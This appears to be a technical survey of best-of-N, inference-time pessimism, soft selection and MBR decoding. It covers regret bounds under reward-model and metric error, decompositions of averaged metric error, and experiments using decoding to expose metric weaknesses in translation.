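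Huang and colleagues ask how much can go wrong when all one knows about a scorer is its average error. For a fixed prompt, write *p*(*y*) for the model's probability of output *y*, *u*(*y*) for its true utility and *q*(*y*) for its score, with both utility and score between 0 and 1. The mean squared error over the model's own outputs is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_y p(y)\,\bigl(q(y)-u(y)\bigr)^2.$$

An error of size Δ on an output with probability *p* adds only *p*Δ² to this sum, so a scorer can be badly wrong about a rare output and still have a small average error. If ε is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.1 on an output that occurs once in 100 samples, and as large as 1, the full width of the scale, on an output that occurs once in 10,000.

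The second quantity in the analysis is coverage, which describes how readily the model produces the outputs one would like to have. Let *p*\* be the distribution of outputs from an ideal selection rule. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \sum_y \frac{p^*(y)^2}{p(y)}.$$

If the ideal rule always returns one particular translation, *C* is 1 divided by the model's probability of producing that translation. *C* is 10 if the model produces it 10% of the time and 100 if the model produces it 1% of the time, so a large *C* means poor coverage. Regret in this analysis is the expected true utility of the ideal rule minus that of the actual rule, so it includes the loss when a good output never enters the pool.

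Huang and colleagues first prove a limit on every selection rule, however many samples it uses. For any rule, and any coefficient *C* from 16 up to the largest possible for the model, there are scores and true utilities, consistent with the error ε, for which

$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

In the proof, every output has the same score, so the scores can't help the rule choose between outputs. If the rule's outputs are distributed very differently from the model's, the true utilities can be set so that a random sample from the model would have been better. If the two distributions are close, the utilities can be set to favour outputs the rule seldom returns. The scorer's average error is the same under both sets of utilities, so no rule can guard against both.

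This is a lower bound on the worst case for each rule, which the analysis of MBR decoding by Ichihara and colleagues lacked. With ε = 0.01 and *C* = 100, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.025 from the average error alone, though a particular metric with that average error may still lead to the best choice every time.

### The best number of candidates

For best-of-*N*, the paper proves an upper bound with one part that falls as the pool grows and one that rises. Without constants and logarithms, it is

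$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first part accounts for the risk that the pool contains too few good outputs, and the second accounts for errors in the scores. Best-of-*N* can return an output only if it is in the pool, and the chance of that is at most *N* times the output's probability in a single draw. Selection can therefore raise the mean squared error by a factor of at most *N*, so the average size of the error among selected outputs is at most ε√*N*.

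With ε = 0.01 and *C* = 10, the bound works out as follows.

| Candidates | *C*/*N* | ε√*N* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best pool size here is about 160. With 10,000 candidates the bound reaches 1, the largest possible regret, so it is uninformative. In general the best size grows in proportion to (*C*/ε)^(2/3), but in practice nobody knows *C* or ε for a given sentence, and both vary between sentences.

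Huang and colleagues also show that the rising part is not an artefact of the proof. For each *N* above a minimum, they construct a case with good coverage in which best-of-*N* loses about ε√*N*. The case changes with *N*, because the overrated output has to be rare enough to add little to the average error but common enough to appear among *N* draws. The theorem shows that a small average error cannot rule out a large loss at any particular pool size. It does not prove that a given metric will do steadily worse as its pool grows.

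A second lower bound limits how quickly a better scorer improves best-of-*N*. For any choice of *N*, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-*N* has a regret of about ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error. The general limit falls in proportion to ε, but cutting the error to a thousandth would cut the best-of-*N* bound only to a hundredth.

Best-of-*N* does better under a stricter condition, which limits the largest ratio *p*\*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) for any output instead of the average ratio. The first part of the bound becomes e^(−*N*/*C*), where *C* is now the largest ratio. If the target is a single translation with a probability of 10%, the average and largest ratios are both 10. The bound then reaches its minimum at about 50 candidates, where it is 0.08 instead of 0.19. Under this condition, best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N* is close to the best that any rule can guarantee.

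### A rule that limits how far selection can go

In best-of-*N*, the pool size controls both how many good outputs the system can find and how strongly it favours rare outputs. Huang and colleagues propose a rule called inference-time pessimism, which uses a separate setting, β, to control how strongly rare outputs are favoured.

1. Draw *N* candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max{(*q*(*y*) − λ)/β, 0} over the candidates equals 1.
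3. Use max{(*q*(*y*) − λ)/β, 0} as the weight of each candidate, so that anything scoring below the threshold has a weight of zero.
4. Go through a set of candidates in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The pessimistic rule multiplies an output's probability by its weight, which is at most (1 − λ)/β, while best-of-*N* can multiply that probability by as much as *N*. A rare output with a very high score therefore stays fairly rare under the pessimistic rule, even with unlimited samples.

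In the three-output example, β = 0.05 gives a threshold of about 0.41 when the number of samples is very large. The good output has a weight of 9.9 and the rare one a weight of 11.9, so the rule returns the good output 98.8% of the time and the rare one 1.2% of the time. Best-of-*N* with 10,000 candidates almost always returned the rare one. Setting β = 0.2 is too cautious, because the rule then accepts so many common outputs that the expected true utility drops to 0.50.

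With enough samples, the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting β to ε/√*C* makes each of the three parts equal to ε√*C*, which matches the general lower bound up to a constant factor. More samples cannot push the regret above this limit, but they can reduce quality if the regret starts below it. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε and *C*, which are unknown.

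Both rules were tested on GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 school mathematics problems where the true utility is whether the final answer is right. Pools were resampled from about 20,000 responses to each problem. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single random response for one language model, Mistral-7B, with pools of up to 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
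|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the smallest reward model, picking the highest-scoring response from a huge pool gave worse results than picking one at random, but with the largest, best-of-8,192 did much better than pessimism, which achieved only part of the gain. For one problem, Huang and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for responses from another language model, Gemma-2-2B. The highest-scoring right answer scored above every wrong one, so picking the top score from a large enough pool would always give a right answer.

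The comparison also favors pessimism more than it appears to, because the authors used the best β for each combination but kept *N* at 8,192 for best-of-*N*. When they chose *N* well, the two rules performed about equally. They attribute this to the all-or-nothing scoring of the answers, under which the average and strict coverage coefficients are equal.

### What each analysis assumes about rare outputs

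Aminian and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about large pools because they start from a different measure of error. They study soft best-of-*N*, which draws the output at random from the pool with probabilities proportional to e^(κ*q*(*y*)). A setting of κ = 0 gives a plain random sample, and as κ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-*N*. Their error measure changes with κ too:

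$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \sum_y p(y)\, e^{\kappa (q(y)-u(y))^2}.$$

For κ close to zero this is the mean squared error. As κ grows it approaches the largest squared error on any output, so the bound for ordinary best-of-*N* depends on the worst error instead of the average. With *e* for the size of that error, *C*_q for one over the probability of the metric's favourite output and *C*_u for one over the probability of the truly best output, the bound is

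$$\text{regret} \le e\,\bigl(\sqrt{C_q}+\sqrt{C_u}\bigr) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\Bigl(1+\frac{C_q-1}{N}\Bigr)}.$$

The first part does not depend on *N* and the last part goes to zero as *N* grows, so the bound approaches a finite value instead of growing with √*N*.

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. If the pool contains the best output, the argument for a fixed list of candidates limits regret to 2*e*. The chance that the pool does not contain it is (1 − 1/*C*_u)ᴺ. Since regret cannot exceed 1, expected regret is at most 2*e* plus that chance. Suppose the largest error is 0.1, the best output has a probability of one in ten, and the output the metric scores highest has a probability of one in a thousand. With unlimited samples, the simpler argument limits expected regret to 0.2, while the published bound is 3.5.

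Neither argument contradicts Huang and colleagues. In the three-output example, the average squared error is 0.002 but the largest error is 1, so a limit based on the largest error allows any loss. In the normal example, a calibrated metric with a correlation of 0.3 has a root-mean-square error of 0.95 standard deviations, so the ε√*N* limit on the average error of the chosen output is 30 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates. The actual average error is about 0.76 standard deviations, the same as for an output picked at random, because errors in that example are no larger among high scores than elsewhere.

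Soft selection can help when the worst error is large. In the three-output example with unlimited samples, the expected true utility is 0.97 at κ = 8. At κ = 100, the rare output is again selected almost every time, and the expected true utility falls below 0.01. Huang and colleagues point out that exponential weights of this kind can miss the best guarantee whatever the value of κ, because an output's probability can grow exponentially with its score.

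Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection with a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-*N* chose worse answers when the pool was large, and softer selection reduced this decline. Another language model judged the answers, so the measurements of quality were only as accurate as its judgements.

### Penalising outputs that look unfamiliar

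A system could still choose the highest-scoring candidate if it could identify unreliable scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. Its predictions are accurate for responses like those in its training data but poor for unusual ones. Yu, Wu and Block subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and choose the candidate with the highest result. They call the earlier pessimistic rule, which Block also worked on, too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones.

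The study sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. It trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Accuracy with 512 candidates was as follows:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
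| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from 79.3% to 71.5% as the pool grew. The penalty removed most of this fall, but accuracy still dropped 1.5 points from its peak of 82.6%, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with *N*.

The last column shows that ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding strange answers. Some of it may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line.

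Larger versions of the second network reproduced the representations more accurately but chose worse answers, because they were also accurate on unusual responses. Yu and colleagues prove that the method can work in a simplified linear setting, where the remaining regret becomes negligible relative to the quality of the best candidate as the pool grows, whereas in the normal example regret stayed at 70% of that quality for every pool size. The method depends on overrated outputs being recognisably unusual. A metric may also overrate ordinary outputs, such as fluent translations with a wrong number, and a penalty on unfamiliarity would not correct those errors.

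### From reward models to translation metrics

The mathematics of best-of-*N* applies unchanged to QE reranking, because the proofs require only independent samples, a score for each and a true utility. The measured effects may not carry over, because they depend on the scorer's actual mistakes.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are closely related, although separate research communities developed them. Fewer than 10% of the citations in his sample are from one field to the other. Both kinds of model learn from human judgements and pick up accidental patterns, such as a preference for a certain style. Both can also agree with people on typical outputs but disagree with them on rare ones, and the results on large pools depend on this last property.

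A reward model has to judge everything from poetry to refusals of dangerous requests, while a translation metric has one narrow task with fairly clear criteria, and this affects how much to expect from each. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a QE metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on difficult pairs of translations from a benchmark for reward models. For English into Chinese, it picked the translation that people preferred in 86% of pairs, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. For English into German, it scored 68% to GPT-4o's 61%. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese.

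A specialised metric can therefore be as accurate as a much larger model in some translation directions, but not all. However, the benchmark tests whether a metric can identify the better of two given translations. It does not involve searching hundreds of samples for the one that the metric overrates most, so good results on it are compatible with either the normal example or the three-output one.

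Reward models often learn only which of two outputs people prefer, so the scale of their scores is arbitrary. Metrics such as COMET learn to predict human ratings, so their mean squared error is easier to interpret, although Gehrmann notes that metrics are often poorly calibrated too.

Translation quality also comes in degrees, whereas GSM8K answers are right or wrong. Huang and colleagues expect finer measures of quality to separate the two coverage coefficients, which would leave best-of-*N* further from the best possible rule. On the other hand, metrics such as MetricX-25 are already trained on artificial examples of some strange outputs. Only measurements of how translation quality changes with pool size can show which influence is stronger at the sizes systems use.

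### How MBR decoding differs

MBR decoding compares each candidate with many pseudo-references, which gives it some protection from strange outputs. A strange output can be chosen only if the metric overrates it against most of the references.

Jinnai and colleagues describe the MBR score as a measure of how close an output is to the centre of the samples. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions and used the similarity of sentence embeddings as the metric. The correlation between a response's MBR score and its distance from the centre, measured along the ten main directions of variation, was −0.85. They also prove that the MBR choice is the single output with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the whole set of samples, if the cost of moving from one text to another is the negative of the metric's score.

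The correlation is less informative than it may seem, because when the metric is embedding similarity, outputs near the centre score highly almost by construction. COMET does not measure similarity this way, so it could give an odd candidate a high score against every reference, as the faulty metric did in the train example.

Favouring outputs close to the centre can also rule out good ones. In the three-output example, if the outputs share nothing, MBR decoding returns the most frequent one, which is useless, because it matches 89.9% of the samples. This avoids the rare output that ruins best-of-*N*, but it never finds the good one. Jinnai and colleagues therefore add the MBR score to the reward model's score with an adjustable weight, and report that the combination did better than either method alone on two collections of general requests.

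The ε√*N* limit on the error of the chosen output also applies to MBR decoding. Like best-of-*N*, MBR decoding returns one of *N* samples, so it can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most *N*. Here, ε measures the error in average scores against everything the model could produce. Sampling error adds to the error covered by this limit.

A larger sample helps an output that the metric overrates against nearly every reference in two ways. If the model produces the output once in 1,000 draws, it appears in about 10% of pools of 100 and 63% of pools of 1,000. When it does appear, the larger pool's steadier scores make it more likely to be chosen. Drawing 1,000 pseudo-references for a fixed set of 100 candidates would steady the scores without making the output more likely to appear. It would also take 100,000 comparisons instead of a million, but it would miss good translations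 that only the larger pool would contain.

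## Splitting a metric's scoring error into parts

### An identity for averaged scores

MBR decoding averages many metric scores for each candidate, and the average is often closer to the human rating than the individual scores are. In *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2025) work out how much closer, using an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s for averaging the predictions of several neural networks.

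Let *u* be the rating people would give a candidate, and let *m*₁ to *m*ₙ be its metric scores against *n* pseudo-references, with mean *m̄*. The error of any one score is the error of the mean plus that score's distance from the mean:

$$u - m_j = (u - \bar m) + (\bar m - m_j).$$

Squaring both sides gives two squares and a cross term. Averaged over the *n* scores, the cross term vanishes, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

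$$(u-\bar m)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(u-m_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\bar m-m_j)^2.$$

The squared error of the averaged score equals the average squared error of the single scores minus their spread. Kamigaito and colleagues call the average squared error "bias" and the spread "diversity", and average both over all the candidates. "Bias" is confusing here because in statistics it usually means only the constant part of an error, and this term also includes random noise. "Single-score error" and "spread" are clearer names.

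Suppose people would rate a candidate 0.6 and the metric gives it 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The single-score error is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/3 = 0.0467 and the spread is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 = 0.0067. The difference is 0.04, which is the squared error of the mean score, 0.8.

Because the spread is subtracted, more spread reduces the squared error of the mean only if the single-score error stays the same. Scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 have four times the spread of the original three, but the spread and the single-score error both rise by 0.02, to 0.0267 and 0.0667, so the squared error of the mean is still 0.04. Scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have the same spread as the original three, but their errors cancel completely because they fall equally on both sides of the human rating.

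### Errors that averaging cannot cancel

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, use a related formula that separates the errors scores share from those they do not. It gives the expected squared error over repeated draws of the scores:

$$E\bigl[(\bar m-u)^2\bigr] = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{var} + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)\text{cov}.$$

Bias is the average error over endless repetitions. The variance (var) measures how much a single score varies, and the covariance (cov) measures how far two scores vary together. Only the variance term shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

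This applies to a metric if we count its training among the things that vary, since a different random seed would have produced a slightly different metric. Suppose every metric of a certain type overrates a candidate by 0.05, each training run adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each pseudo-reference adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. All the scores from one metric share the error from its training run, so their covariance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The expected squared error is 0.045 with one pseudo-reference, 0.009 with ten and 0.0054 with 100, and it never falls below 0.005. Averaging over eight metrics from different training runs would lower that limit to about 0.0028. Neither more pseudo-references nor more training runs would remove the 0.0025 that comes from the 0.05 overrating common to all metrics of that type.

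Diverse pseudo-references therefore help with errors that depend on the pseudo-reference, and diverse metrics help with errors that differ between metrics. If every metric in the set overrates fluent translations with the wrong meaning, their average score for those translations will also be too high.

Brown and colleagues also show why spread is hard to increase on its own. In expectation,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{single-score error} &= \text{bias}^2 + \Omega,\\ \text{spread} &= \Omega - \Bigl[\frac{1}{n}\,\text{var} + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)\text{cov}\Bigr].\end{aligned}$$

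The shared quantity Ω is the variance of the scores plus a term for any differences between their expected values. If the pseudo-references all come from the same sampler, those differences are zero and Ω equals the variance. With ten pseudo-references, raising the variance by 0.01 then adds 0.01 to the single-score error but only 0.009 to the spread, so the error of the averaged score rises by 0.001. More spread reduces the error only if it comes from lower covariance.

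Kamigaito and colleagues present this trade-off as a theorem about MBR decoding, but their printed version takes the variance across candidates instead of across repeated draws, so it fails for a perfect metric. If people rate two candidates 0.9 and 0.5 and the metric agrees exactly, the single-score error is zero, but the printed formula gives 0.04. The version by Brown and colleagues, applied to one candidate at a time, does not have this problem. Kamigaito and colleagues also give a simpler result, which is correct, that the spread approaches zero as the single-score error does. The spread can never exceed the single-score error because the other part of that error is squared and cannot be negative.

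### What a larger sample can add

Kamigaito and colleagues also ask how much any selection rule could learn from a larger sample. Let *H* be the uncertainty, in bits, about which of *K* candidates people would choose, and let *I* be the number of bits by which the sample reduces it. Any rule misses the candidate people prefer with probability at least (*H* − *I* − 1)/log₂*K*, and the best possible rule does so with probability at most (*H* − *I*)/2. With 64 equally likely candidates, *H* is 6 bits. If the sample reduces that by 5 bits, the best rule misses the preferred candidate between 0% and 50% of the time.

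The paper then splits *I* into what each sample reveals separately and a term for how the samples overlap. It mistakenly concludes that *I* can fall as well as rise when the sample grows, although only the overlap term can fall. The proof is in a companion paper on the layers of language models, *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Extra data cannot reduce the information already available, since a rule could ignore them, and a later step in the proof's own appendix shows that no addition lowers *I*.

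A larger sample still does not guarantee a better choice. New samples may add no information, and MBR decoding is a fixed rule that may misuse the available information, as it did in the earlier example of averaging with a faulty metric. A rule that accounted for the metric's bias could have used the same scores to choose correctly.

If the samples are independent of one another once the preferred candidate is known, each added sample contributes less information the more samples there already are. Kamigaito and colleagues use this to explain the diminishing returns that experiments find. They consider the condition natural because the model generates samples independently. The condition is doubtful for metric scores, though, because a metric that overrates a candidate against one pseudo-reference will often overrate it against others, and knowing which candidate people prefer does not remove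 that link.

### Tests on translation, summarisation and captioning

The experiments covered translation from English into German and Russian, summarization of dialogues (SAMSum) and news articles (XSum), and image captioning (MSCOCO and NoCaps). For each input, the model generated 64 candidates by epsilon sampling and between 4 and 64 pseudo-references by one of five methods: beam search, ancestral sampling, nucleus sampling, epsilon sampling, or top-*k* sampling with *k* = 10, which draws each token from the ten most probable. The metric for both choosing and evaluating outputs was COMET for translation and BERTScore for the other tasks.

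Having people rate every candidate would have cost too much, so Kamigaito and colleagues replaced the human rating with the metric's own score against a human-written reference. The comparison shows how much scores differ between pseudo-references and human references, but not where the metric disagrees with people, because both scores come from the metric. In the terms of the regret bound, the test covers sampling error and model error but not metric error.

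To justify the substitution, they cite a correlation of 0.990 between COMET and human ratings for English into German. That correlation was calculated from the average scores of whole translation systems, and averaging cancels out many errors on single sentences. Agreement on single translations is much weaker, as the results for MetricX-25 showed.

For each dataset, they combined the five sampling methods with five sample sizes and correlated each measure with the quality of the chosen outputs across the 25 settings. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the six datasets. A positive number means that lower error or greater spread went with better outputs. In the "other judge" columns, BLEURT scored the outputs, except on SAMSum, where a variant of chrF did.

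| Measure | All candidates | All, other judge | Chosen candidate | Chosen, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score error | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Spread | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

When the same metric chose the translations and judged them, the squared error of the averaged score predicted quality better than either of its parts. Kamigaito and colleagues describe the results with other judges as consistent with this, but the English-to-Russian results were not. When BLEURT replaced COMET as the judge, the correlation between quality and squared error over all candidates fell from 0.60 to −0.06, while the correlation for spread rose from 0.64 to 0.88. Settings whose scores were close to the COMET score against the human reference were therefore no more likely to produce translations that scored well on BLEURT.

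Sample size may explain part of these correlations. With independent pseudo-references, the expected spread is proportional to 1 − 1/*n*, so the spread rises by about 31% between *n* = 4 and *n* = 64 even if the sampler stays the same. Over the same range, noise in the average falls and output quality usually rises.

Spread also includes variation that does not affect which candidate is chosen. If every candidate scores 0.2 higher against one pseudo-reference than against another, the spread increases but the ranking does not change.

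### Retraining the metric with different seeds

Kamigaito and colleagues varied the metric itself by training eight versions of COMET from different random seeds, then averaged their scores. They did the same with the language model behind BERTScore. The table shows results with 64 pseudo-references for one version of the metric and for all eight. The figures are COMET scores for translation and BERTScore for the other tasks, both multiplied by 100.

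| Dataset | Beam search | Ancestral sampling | Epsilon sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 85.8 → 85.9 | 85.9 → 86.1 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
| English–Russian | 87.1 → 87.2 | 87.5 → 87.6 | 87.7 → 87.8 |
| SAMSum | 29.7 → 29.7 | 29.7 → 30.1 | 28.5 → 28.7 |
| XSum | 54.4 → 54.4 | 56.1 → 56.2 | 56.4 → 56.5 |
| MSCOCO | 56.3 → 56.3 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 56.7 → 56.8 |
| NoCaps | 50.2 → 50.2 | 48.6 → 49.0 | 49.5 → 49.7 |

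The gains are at most 0.4 points. For English into German with ancestral sampling, using eight versions took 1,549 seconds instead of 274 and needed about six times as much memory. The choice of sampler often mattered more, and no sampler was best everywhere. Beam search gave the least varied pseudo-references and did worst on translation, as Ohashi and colleagues had found, but best on NoCaps.

The extra versions increased the spread for the two translation tasks and SAMSum but not for the other three datasets. With ancestral sampling, NoCaps still gained 0.4 points, as much as SAMSum did, so greater spread cannot fully explain the gains. Kamigaito and colleagues note that the single-score error also fell in some cases, which is another benefit of averaging several metrics.

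Gains should be small if versions trained on the same ratings make mostly the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging eight versions removes only 17.5% of the error variance, compared with 70% at a correlation of 0.2. Combining metrics with different designs and training data should therefore help more, and human raters have evaluated such combinations. The seed experiment cannot measure errors common to all versions of COMET, because COMET also scored the results.

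### Four components of an MBR score

Instead of the error, Sakai and colleagues split the MBR score itself. They divide every score by the total over all candidates and pseudo-references, so that the scores add up to 1 and behave like joint probabilities *P*(*y*, *r*). A joint probability can be written as *P*(*y*|*r*)*P*(*r*) or as *P*(*r*|*y*)*P*(*y*). The method combines both forms and gives each factor an adjustable weight:

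$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_r \sqrt{P(r\mid y)^{\alpha}\,P(y)^{\beta}\,P(y\mid r)^{\gamma}\,P(r)^{\delta}}.$$

They call this a noisy-channel decomposition, after an older approach to translation that also combined probabilities in both directions. For *P*(*r*|*y*), they swap the metric's inputs, scoring the pseudo-reference as if it were the candidate. When the metric is asymmetric, this adds information that ordinary MBR decoding does not use.

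In the train example, the scores against "The train is delayed" add up to 2.28, as do those against "The train is running late". The scores against "The train has been cancelled" add up to 1.86. Dividing each sum by the total of 6.42 gives a *P*(*r*) of 0.36 for each of the first two pseudo-references and 0.29 for the third. A larger δ therefore reduces the influence of unusual pseudo-references like the third.

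Sakai and colleagues tested nine values of each weight, from 0 to 2, on translation between English and German, Japanese and Chinese. They used 256 candidates per sentence and the same metric to choose the translations and evaluate them. The effect of increasing each weight depended on the metric.

| Component | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference given candidate, *α* | Worse | Worse | Worse above 0.25 | Better up to about 1.25–1.5 |
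| Candidate, *β* | Slightly better | Slightly better | Little effect | Little effect |
| Candidate given reference, *γ* | Worse above 1 | Worse above 1 | Fairly stable | Fairly stable |
| Reference, *δ* | Better | Varies | Varies | Better |

The components *P*(*r*|*y*) and *P*(*r*) had the most influence. With BERTScore, the patterns were similar on three summarisation datasets and two captioning datasets, so they seem to depend more on the metric than on the task. The paper gives one example of the practical gain, which was small. The weights that worked best on the 2022 English-to-German test set raised chrF on the 2023 set from 50.05 to 50.18.

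The baseline also has a problem. The paper treats weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1 as ordinary MBR decoding because, it says, the square root does not affect the ranking. But the formula takes the root of each joint score before summing, which can change the ranking. For example, joint scores of 0.09 and 0.02 have a larger sum than 0.05 and 0.05, but their square roots have a smaller sum. The formula matches ordinary MBR decoding only with weights of 0, 0, 2 and 2. If the baseline score of 50.05 was computed from the formula as printed, it is not quite the score of ordinary MBR decoding.

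The test shows which components help a metric find outputs that it scores highly against human references. It uses no human ratings, so it does not show whether people would prefer those outputs.

### Which measure of error predicts the choice

Analyses of metric error measure it in different ways. Ichihara and colleagues use the largest gap between the metric's scores and human ratings. This bounds the error on every candidate but is impractical to measure, since any unexamined output could have a larger gap. Huang and colleagues use the mean squared error on the model's own samples, which researchers can estimate by having people rate some of them. They chose it because it is the most common measure in reward model theory, and they note that tighter measures may exist, so their bounds may be too pessimistic. Metric developers mostly report correlation with human ratings.

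All three can favour the wrong metric when the task is to choose one candidate. Here are two invented metrics scoring the same five translations.

| Candidate | Human rating | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Largest gap | | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0016 | 0.154 |
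| Correlation | | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Regret of the choice | | 0.10 | 0 |

Metric P is far better than Q on every measure, yet it picks B and loses 0.10, while Q picks the best translation. Over many sentences, P would almost certainly do better. But P's accuracy on C, D and E, which produces most of its high correlation, does not help it choose between A and B.

Correlation can mislead, even over a large test set, if it pools translations of different sentences. Some sentences are easy and nearly all their translations are good, while others are hard. Suppose the variance in quality between sentences is four times the variance among the candidates for one sentence. A metric that measured only how hard each sentence was would have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with human ratings, but it would give all the candidates for a sentence the same score and so be useless for choosing among them.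 For decoding, the correlation has to be computed separately for each sentence, over candidates like those the decoder will choose from.

Even that measure counts every candidate equally, although the decoder returns only one. Metric P's regret comes entirely from its errors on A and B. Measuring regret directly requires knowing which candidate is best, which could mean collecting 64 human ratings per sentence for pools like those of Kamigaito and colleagues.

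## Experiments that use decoding to find what a metric misses

Researchers can find a particular fault in a metric without human ratings, which they need to measure regret. They have a decoder choose translations by maximising the metric, count one kind of error in its output, and compare the count with that for beam search or for a decoder that used another metric. If the metric penalises the error too lightly, the decoder will choose more candidates that contain it, which raises the count.

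Correlation with human ratings can easily hide a fault in a metric, because the correlation mostly reflects common outputs. Most rated translations get their numbers right, so a metric that ignored numbers would lose little correlation. But some of a decoder's random samples will have the wrong number, which the metric would not penalize.

### Length and word frequency

In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) applied the idea to metrics that count overlap. They trained translation models for several language pairs, drew up to 100 samples per sentence, and ran MBR decoding with variants of BLEU, METEOR and chrF. Two of the chrF variants differ only in how they weigh recall (how much of the reference the candidate covers) against precision (how much of the candidate appears in the reference). Giving recall more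 weight relative to precision rewards longer candidates. The table gives the average number of tokens per translation.

| | German–French | Azerbaijani–English |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 20.19 | 15.54 |
| Random sample | 19.99 | 15.15 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 19.62 | 14.45 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 | 14.41 |
| MBR with chrF, favouring recall | 20.89 | 15.88 |
| MBR with chrF, favouring precision | 18.02 | 12.99 |

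Random samples had nearly the right length, so the model did not cause the length errors. Changing one setting in the metric made the chosen translations 14% shorter in French and 18% shorter in English. Müller and Sennrich also scored each pair of samples in both directions and combined the two scores, which weights precision and recall equally. The output was still too short, at 19.40 and 14.16 tokens for the recall-favouring variant.

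They then grouped tokens by frequency in the training data. MBR decoding produced common tokens too often and rare ones not often enough, though the imbalance was smaller than with beam search. Their explanation is that few samples contain any given rare word, so a candidate that uses it overlaps less with the rest. I think the consensus rule is as responsible for this as the metrics are, because an unusual but correct word lowers a candidate's average under any metric that rewards shared wording.

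Some errors were rarer with MBR decoding than with beam search. When about 10% of the training examples had a copy of the source sentence in place of a translation, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs.

### Wrong numbers and names chosen by COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) ran this kind of test on a learned metric in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained models on about 5.6 million sentence pairs to translate between German and English, and drew 100 samples for each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction. They ran MBR decoding with BLEU, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) and two versions of COMET, one trained on direct assessments and the other on MQM scores.

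When the researchers read the output, they noticed wrong numbers and misspelt names in translations that COMET had chosen, even where most of the samples had them right. One translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. To count such errors, they used search patterns to extract numbers from the source and the translation, then measured the match with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 when the two sets agree. For names, they used a language-processing tool to find people's names in the translation and in a human reference.

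| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
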